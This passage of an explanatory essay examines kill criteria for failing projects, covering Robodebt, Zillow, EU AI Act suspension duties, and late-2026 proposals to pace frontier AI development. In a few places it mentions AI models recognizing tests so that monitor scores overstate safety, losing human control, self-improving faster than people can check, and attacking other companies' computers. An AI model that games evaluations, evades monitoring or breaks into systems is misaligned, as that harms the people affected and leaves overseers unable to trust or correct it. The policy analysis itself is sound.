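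By the end of 2016 the scheme faced public criticism for inaccuracy and possible illegality. The government paused it in January 2017, but only to fix problems in how people interacted with it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had done so intentionally, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues while the two departments were preparing the 2015 proposal. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little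 admissible evidence for a criminal case.

An outside review can prolong a failing scheme if the reviewer depends on the scheme's defenders for the facts. A drug trial's monitoring committee avoids this problem because it sees the results before the sponsor does.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions went against income averaging while Robodebt continued. But each tribunal decision covered only one person's debt, so the government could lose a case and keep using income averaging.

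The scheme ended in November 2019, about two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that parts of the averaging process broke the law. By then the government had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than 750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and in 2020 it agreed to a 1.2 billion settlement.

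The closest thing to a kill criterion was the law, which served as a red-light trigger. Ministers and the heads of the two departments could have stopped the scheme on legal grounds, but nobody had the job of checking it against the law on a set date, and the legal advice stayed with officials who had reasons not to pass it on. Stopping for legal reasons would also have meant repaying the money. The government owed those refunds whether it stopped or not, but they became a visible loss only when it admitted that the debts were unlawful, and that loss grew the longer the scheme ran.

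The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would make bad news harder to hide. It recommended that departments finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, that proposals to Cabinet include any advice on whether they need a change in the law, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended generally pausing the recovery of an individual debt while the person disputes it, but no recommendation sets a condition for suspending a whole system.

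### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018, using algorithms to estimate what they would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It now expected to get back less than it had paid for many of its homes.

On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was pausing new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a labor shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Just over two weeks later, Zillow closed its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, then said that home prices had been much harder to forecast than the company had expected. He told investors that Zillow believed in "taking big swings and failing fast" (Blake, 2021, *5 takeaways from Zillow's nightmare*).

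Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy that quarter. Presumably it had to honor offers that sellers had already accepted. When it decided to stop, nearly half of the expected loss was still to come. The company also cut a quarter of its staff, or about 1,600 to 2,000 people, depending on which report of its workforce is right.

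Zillow does not appear to have announced beforehand what result would make it close the business. But if the algorithm overpaid for a house, the loss appeared in Zillow's own accounts, where the people who could close the business saw it. Robodebt's errors, by contrast, brought money in and harmed the people who received the letters. Zillow could also recover some of its money by selling the houses it had bought, and it offered about 7,000 of them to investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Only a small share of its customers used the service, and they could sell their homes in other ways.

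### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act can require companies to stop using a "high-risk" AI system after release. Such systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants and those that banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. Article 20 applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

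Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This is stricter than the provider's duty, since a provider can choose to correct the system and keep it in use.

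Both articles specify an action and who must take it, but they give no numerical threshold and set no date for a check. A company could postpone its duty by not looking closely enough to have a "reason to consider" that something is wrong. The monitoring requirement is meant to prevent that, and national authorities can also investigate and order a withdrawal themselves.

These duties were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

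The articles would probably not have covered any of these cases, even if they had been in force and all three organizations had operated in Europe. The list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming welfare benefits, but the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people, as Robodebt did. Buying houses is not on the list, and neither is a general chatbot, unless someone uses it for a listed purpose.

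### What deployers have prepared

No survey with a stated method appears to have measured how many deployers had written rollback criteria by late 2026. A useful survey would include questions about what the company measures, what result would make it stop, when it checks, who gives the order, and whether it has ever tried rolling back. Asking only whether a company has a rollback plan would not be enough, because it could answer yes if its engineers knew how to restore an earlier version.

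Deployers who rent a model also depend on its developer to keep the earlier version available. OpenAI says its policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It gave six months for GPT-5, but announced the end of the last two main GPT-4o versions on October 14, 2026, only three months ahead. It may classify them as specialized variants, for which three months is the minimum.

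A deployer that names one of those versions as its fallback would lose it in January 2027. Wu also points out that OpenAI never offered customers a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. Software built on that version could not keep using it, however carefully the deployer had planned.

Keeping part of the old process running is a more dependable fallback. The hospital group could leave a tenth of its bookings with staff, giving up about $0.5 million a year in savings. Those staff's bookings would be a baseline for measuring the system's errors, and the staff could train others. If this cut the cost of going back by half, to $3 million, going back would pay for itself in about 20 months instead of three years.

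## One AI model versus a whole way of building AI

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it offered the model's users newer models built in much the same way. The AI developers that stopped something in 2026 gave up or delayed a single model or training run and carried on with the next. All of these models come from the same paradigm, or general way of building AI, which at present is to train ever larger language models with ever more computing power. The paradigm could fail too, if making models larger stopped improving them, if the models never earned back their cost, or if developers lost control of them. But no company has the authority to stop a paradigm, and nobody has set a date for judging this one.

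### What each commitment costs

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that training GPT-4 used up about $40 million of chips and energy, and that such costs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend held for the three and a half years between the releases of GPT-4 and Astra, a model like Astra would have cost roughly $0.9 billion, not counting staff and failed experiments. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

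Spending on the whole paradigm is hundreds of times larger than spending on one model. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

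Only part of this money is sunk. Cottier and colleagues put the price of the hardware that trained GPT-4 at about $800 million, so the training run used up about 5% of the hardware's value. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, it will have lost the money it spent on electricity and staff time, and some of the chips' value to wear. It can still use the chips, data and methods for the next model.

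The sunk part of the investment in a paradigm is whatever companies could not recover by selling their equipment or using it for something else, and it grows as more of them abandon the paradigm. Suppose a company owns chips that it bought for $100 billion two years ago. If it alone gives up on large language models, it might sell the chips to its rivals for $50 billion. If every company gives up at once, there are few buyers, and the same chips might sell for $10 billion. Each company can therefore think its investment is fairly safe, even though the industry as a whole could recover very little.

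Other sums are not sunk. Anthropic can still decide how to use any unspent part of the $81.3 billion. Its valuation is a forecast by investors, so a fall would hurt shareholders without wasting any chips or electricity. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article, says the company's listing documents show more than $100 billion owed for computing and data centers. If Anthropic must pay this whether or not it uses the computers, the money is in effect already sunk, though not yet spent.

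| Feature | One AI model | The paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | perhaps $0.9 billion on chips and energy | hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Salvage value | high, since the next model uses the same chips, data and methods | high for one company that leaves, low if all leave together |
| Who can stop it | the developer | nobody alone |
| Moments for review | before each stage of training and before release | none in common; each company's budgets and chip purchases |
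| What counts as failure | a dangerous test result or a poor product | disputed: slower progress, poor profits or loss of control |

### How an industry gets locked in

W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how an industry can commit itself to one technology even though nobody chooses it for the industry as a whole. The cause is increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because engineers learn to improve it, suppliers make parts for it and workers train to use it. In Arthur's model, adopters arrive in random order, and each picks whatever suits them best at the time.

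Suppose two technologies, A and B, are competing. Half of all firms naturally prefer A by 3 points and the other half prefer B by 3 points, and each earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. Once A is 4 adopters ahead, even a firm that prefers B will choose A, and so will every firm after it. If firms arrive at random, one technology pulls 4 ahead after 16 firms on average, and each is equally likely to win. If A's lead later reaches 1,000, persuading a newcomer to choose B will take an incentive worth about 1,000 points.

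Each firm in this example makes the best choice for itself, without bias, concern for its reputation, or regard for sunk costs, so the remedies for escalation would change nothing. But the industry may still end up with the worse technology, because B might have overtaken A if it had attracted the early adopters.

Robin Cowan (1990) applied the theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down neutrons. The United States Navy developed them for submarines in the early 1950s because they were compact, and the first large American civilian plant, which opened in 1957, grew out of the naval program. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors and Canada with heavy water, but by the time these were ready for wider sale, light water had a long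 lead in experience and government support. France switched to it around 1970. Cowan noted that engineers considered light water inferior to other designs.

When LILCO abandoned its Shoreham plant, a light-water reactor, it ended one project, while utilities elsewhere kept running reactors of the same general type. Similarly, when a company cancels an AI model, its rivals keep building models the same way, and the company usually does too.

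Some economists doubt that lock-in does much harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that there are few proven cases in which a market stuck with a technology that people knew to be worse and could have replaced at a reasonable cost. Nobody can say how good gas-cooled reactors would be today if they had received as much money as light-water reactors. The same is true of any AI approaches that researchers neglected while enlarging language models.

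The analogy with reactors also has weaknesses. A reactor can run for 40 years or more, while companies replace AI chips every few years and can regularly buy something different. Large language models took the lead in open competition between many developers, whereas light water reactors got their start with a single military customer. But chips, software and engineers' skills have all adapted to large language models, so alternatives look worse in a fair test today than they would after a decade of similar investment.

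The paradigm has also changed from within. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that by one measure OpenAI made little progress in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its models improved in that time mainly through later stages of training and through learning to reason in steps. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A company that had decided in 2023 to abandon large language models if pretraining stalled for two years would have quit in 2025, while the models were still getting better.

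### Why the spending may be justified

There is little commercial evidence that the paradigm is failing. Models are improving quickly and selling well, so investors may be right to put more money into it, and the scale of the investment alone is not a sign of bias.

Whether the returns will be high enough has to be forecast. If the four companies' equipment lasts five years and they want to earn 10% a year, $725 billion of spending has to bring in about $190 billion a year in cash after running costs. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $67 billion a year, and it has to pay for computing and staff out of that. The gap doesn't prove the four companies wrong, because they have many other customers and uses for the equipment, but it does mean their bet depends on several more years of rapid growth.

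A good return for investors can also leave out losses to other people, as the savings from the hospital group's booking system did. If an AI model attacks another company's computers, the developer bears only part of the loss. A paradigm could therefore succeed commercially and still fail a test that counted everyone's losses. The break-ins of 2026 would count as evidence in such a test.

Competition gives developers another reason to continue. Suppose two of them are considering a six-month pause. Each company's pause makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $3 billion to each of them. Pausing costs a company $1 billion in idle staff and computers, plus $5 billion in business lost to the other if it pauses alone.

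| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | gains $5 billion | loses $3 billion |
| The company continues | gains $8 billion | gains nothing |

The company is $3 billion better off if it continues, whatever the rival does. Both will therefore continue, although each would gain $5 billion if both paused. A new decision maker, or a manager with no attachment to past spending, would do the same. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives like these cause a race to the bottom. A rule that binds both companies would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed one in November 2026.

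### Pachocki's shared limit

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become until safety methods catch up. He wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average, over the N tokens of the passage, of how surprised it was by the token that actually came:

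log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI's models improved from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

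Developers can follow the measure throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run before anyone has used the model. It also captures gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its scores. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total surprise of 104 units. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.80, while one that uses 160 tokens scores 0.65 and has already passed Pachocki's danger zone. A regulator could correct for this by measuring surprise per word or per character, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that an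 adjustment would be easy.

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Text also has some randomness that no model can predict, and nobody knows how much. As models approach the floor set by this randomness, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger jumps in ability, so the limit would have to be most exact where developers know least about what a small difference means.

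Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. According to Infocom, outsiders can't verify the published scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

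The proposal also needs a condition for resuming. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He doesn't say how well the successor must work. A full criterion might require it to catch at least 190 of 200 acts of sabotage planted by outside evaluators. But Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognizing tests, so a good test score could overstate how well the monitor works in ordinary use. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe.

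### Amodei's waiting period

In his November 30 essay, Amodei asks Congress for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer has trained a significantly more capable model. During that time, the developer could not use the model to improve later ones. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves faster than people can check them. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety, security and alignment.

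A waiting period is not a kill criterion, because it ends on a set date whatever anyone learns during it. On its own, it resembles a trial of the billing system whose result can't change the decision. Amodei also asks for a power to block unsafe models, with a federal agency setting the thresholds. With that power, the agency could act on problems that testers find during the wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of the wait alone, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. Even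 if each day of waiting always added 2.1 days of delay, as in the 60-day case, one extra year would take a wait of nearly six months.

These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Waiting matters more if the newest model does most of the work, and less if people remain the bottleneck, because then the new model would not have helped much.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's argument that even this wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He calls it an experiment and may lengthen it. For now, the company recommends a wait for everyone that is at least four times as long as its own. The difference makes sense if a long wait puts a company at a disadvantage only when its rivals don't wait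 too, but it also limits what the experiment can show about that disadvantage.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between forbidden work on capabilities and permitted work on safety. That line is hard to draw even for an honest researcher, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful for building the next one.

### OpenAI's statement about control

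Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would be relaxed as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

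This statement is stronger than the Pentagon's about the Sentinel missile because it names an outcome that would make the effort not worth finishing. It applies to a whole way of building AI rather than a single model. But a developer that had escalated its commitment could still agree with the statement, believing that its own way of building superintelligence kept people in control. OpenAI gives no test for whether people are losing control. It says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should go.

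Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Infocom notes that the proposal also leaves the role of governments open. OpenAI says it wants shared limits because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

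The table checks the proposals against the five parts of a kill criterion.

| Proposal | Measurement | Threshold | Date | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's shared limit | perplexity and other tests | not set | not set | go no further until monitoring improves | developers jointly; no enforcer named |
| Amodei's waiting period | whether a model is significantly more capable | not set | 60 to 90 days after training | no use for improving later models, then continue | Congress, then an agency |
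| Amodei's blocking power | capability tests | for the agency to set | before training or use | block the model until its safeguards are adequate | an agency |
| Anthropic's own wait | whether a model advances the frontier | Anthropic's judgment | 14 days after training | no use for improving later models, then continue | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's statement | perplexity, monitoring and other tests | not set | not set | never build superintelligence without human control | "society" |

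The blocking power Amodei proposes comes closest to a complete criterion, because it includes an outside judge and an action that lasts until the problem is solved. It still lacks a number, which he leaves to the agency to set. Before these proposals, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing AI development meant or how it would work. The November proposals partly answer that complaint by naming a measure and a period.

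### Objections about competition and regulators

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, as Hot Air and many others have objected. In the example of the two companies, if a law makes one pause while the other continues, the company that obeys gets the worst result. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts this premise but still favors a pause. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause research soon to show that it is serious, try to negotiate an international agreement, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as it safely can.

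The objection that China would take the lead is stronger against a long halt than a short one. If American companies are several months ahead, a four-month delay may leave them in front, but an indefinite halt would not. Amodei opposes a general halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Other critics think the rules would serve the companies that proposed them. According to OhmyNews, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, says Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. Small companies would then bear costs that a company worth over a trillion dollars can easily afford. Amodei says the rules are meant entirely or mostly for leading developers. Lawmakers could settle this point by raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the number California and New York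 both use.

Critics who want stricter rules also doubt Anthropic's intentions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, a draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei's essay asks that the government be able to block models even when the danger is not imminent, and that states remain free to go further in most areas. Whether Anthropic supports a bill with those terms will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

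Even a sincere and well-funded agency might fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could give companies official backing to continue. The Ombudsman's review of Robodebt had that effect, though officials had withheld the facts in that case. Embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, another of Amodei's principles, would make facts harder to withhold but would not help if nobody knows them.

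In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would regulate the whole paradigm. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal regulations are in place. This would avoid having to judge each model, but people would lose the benefits of systems that might have been safe, and someone would still have to define when a machine has surpassed people.

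None of these measures is law. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled under the Republicans, and the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 but may face resistance from the White House, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Delay is also a problem because Anthropic has joined MSCI's indexes, so index funds now hold its shares for savers in many countries. If a regulator blocks one of the company's models next year, it will reduce the value of their savings and give them a reason to object.
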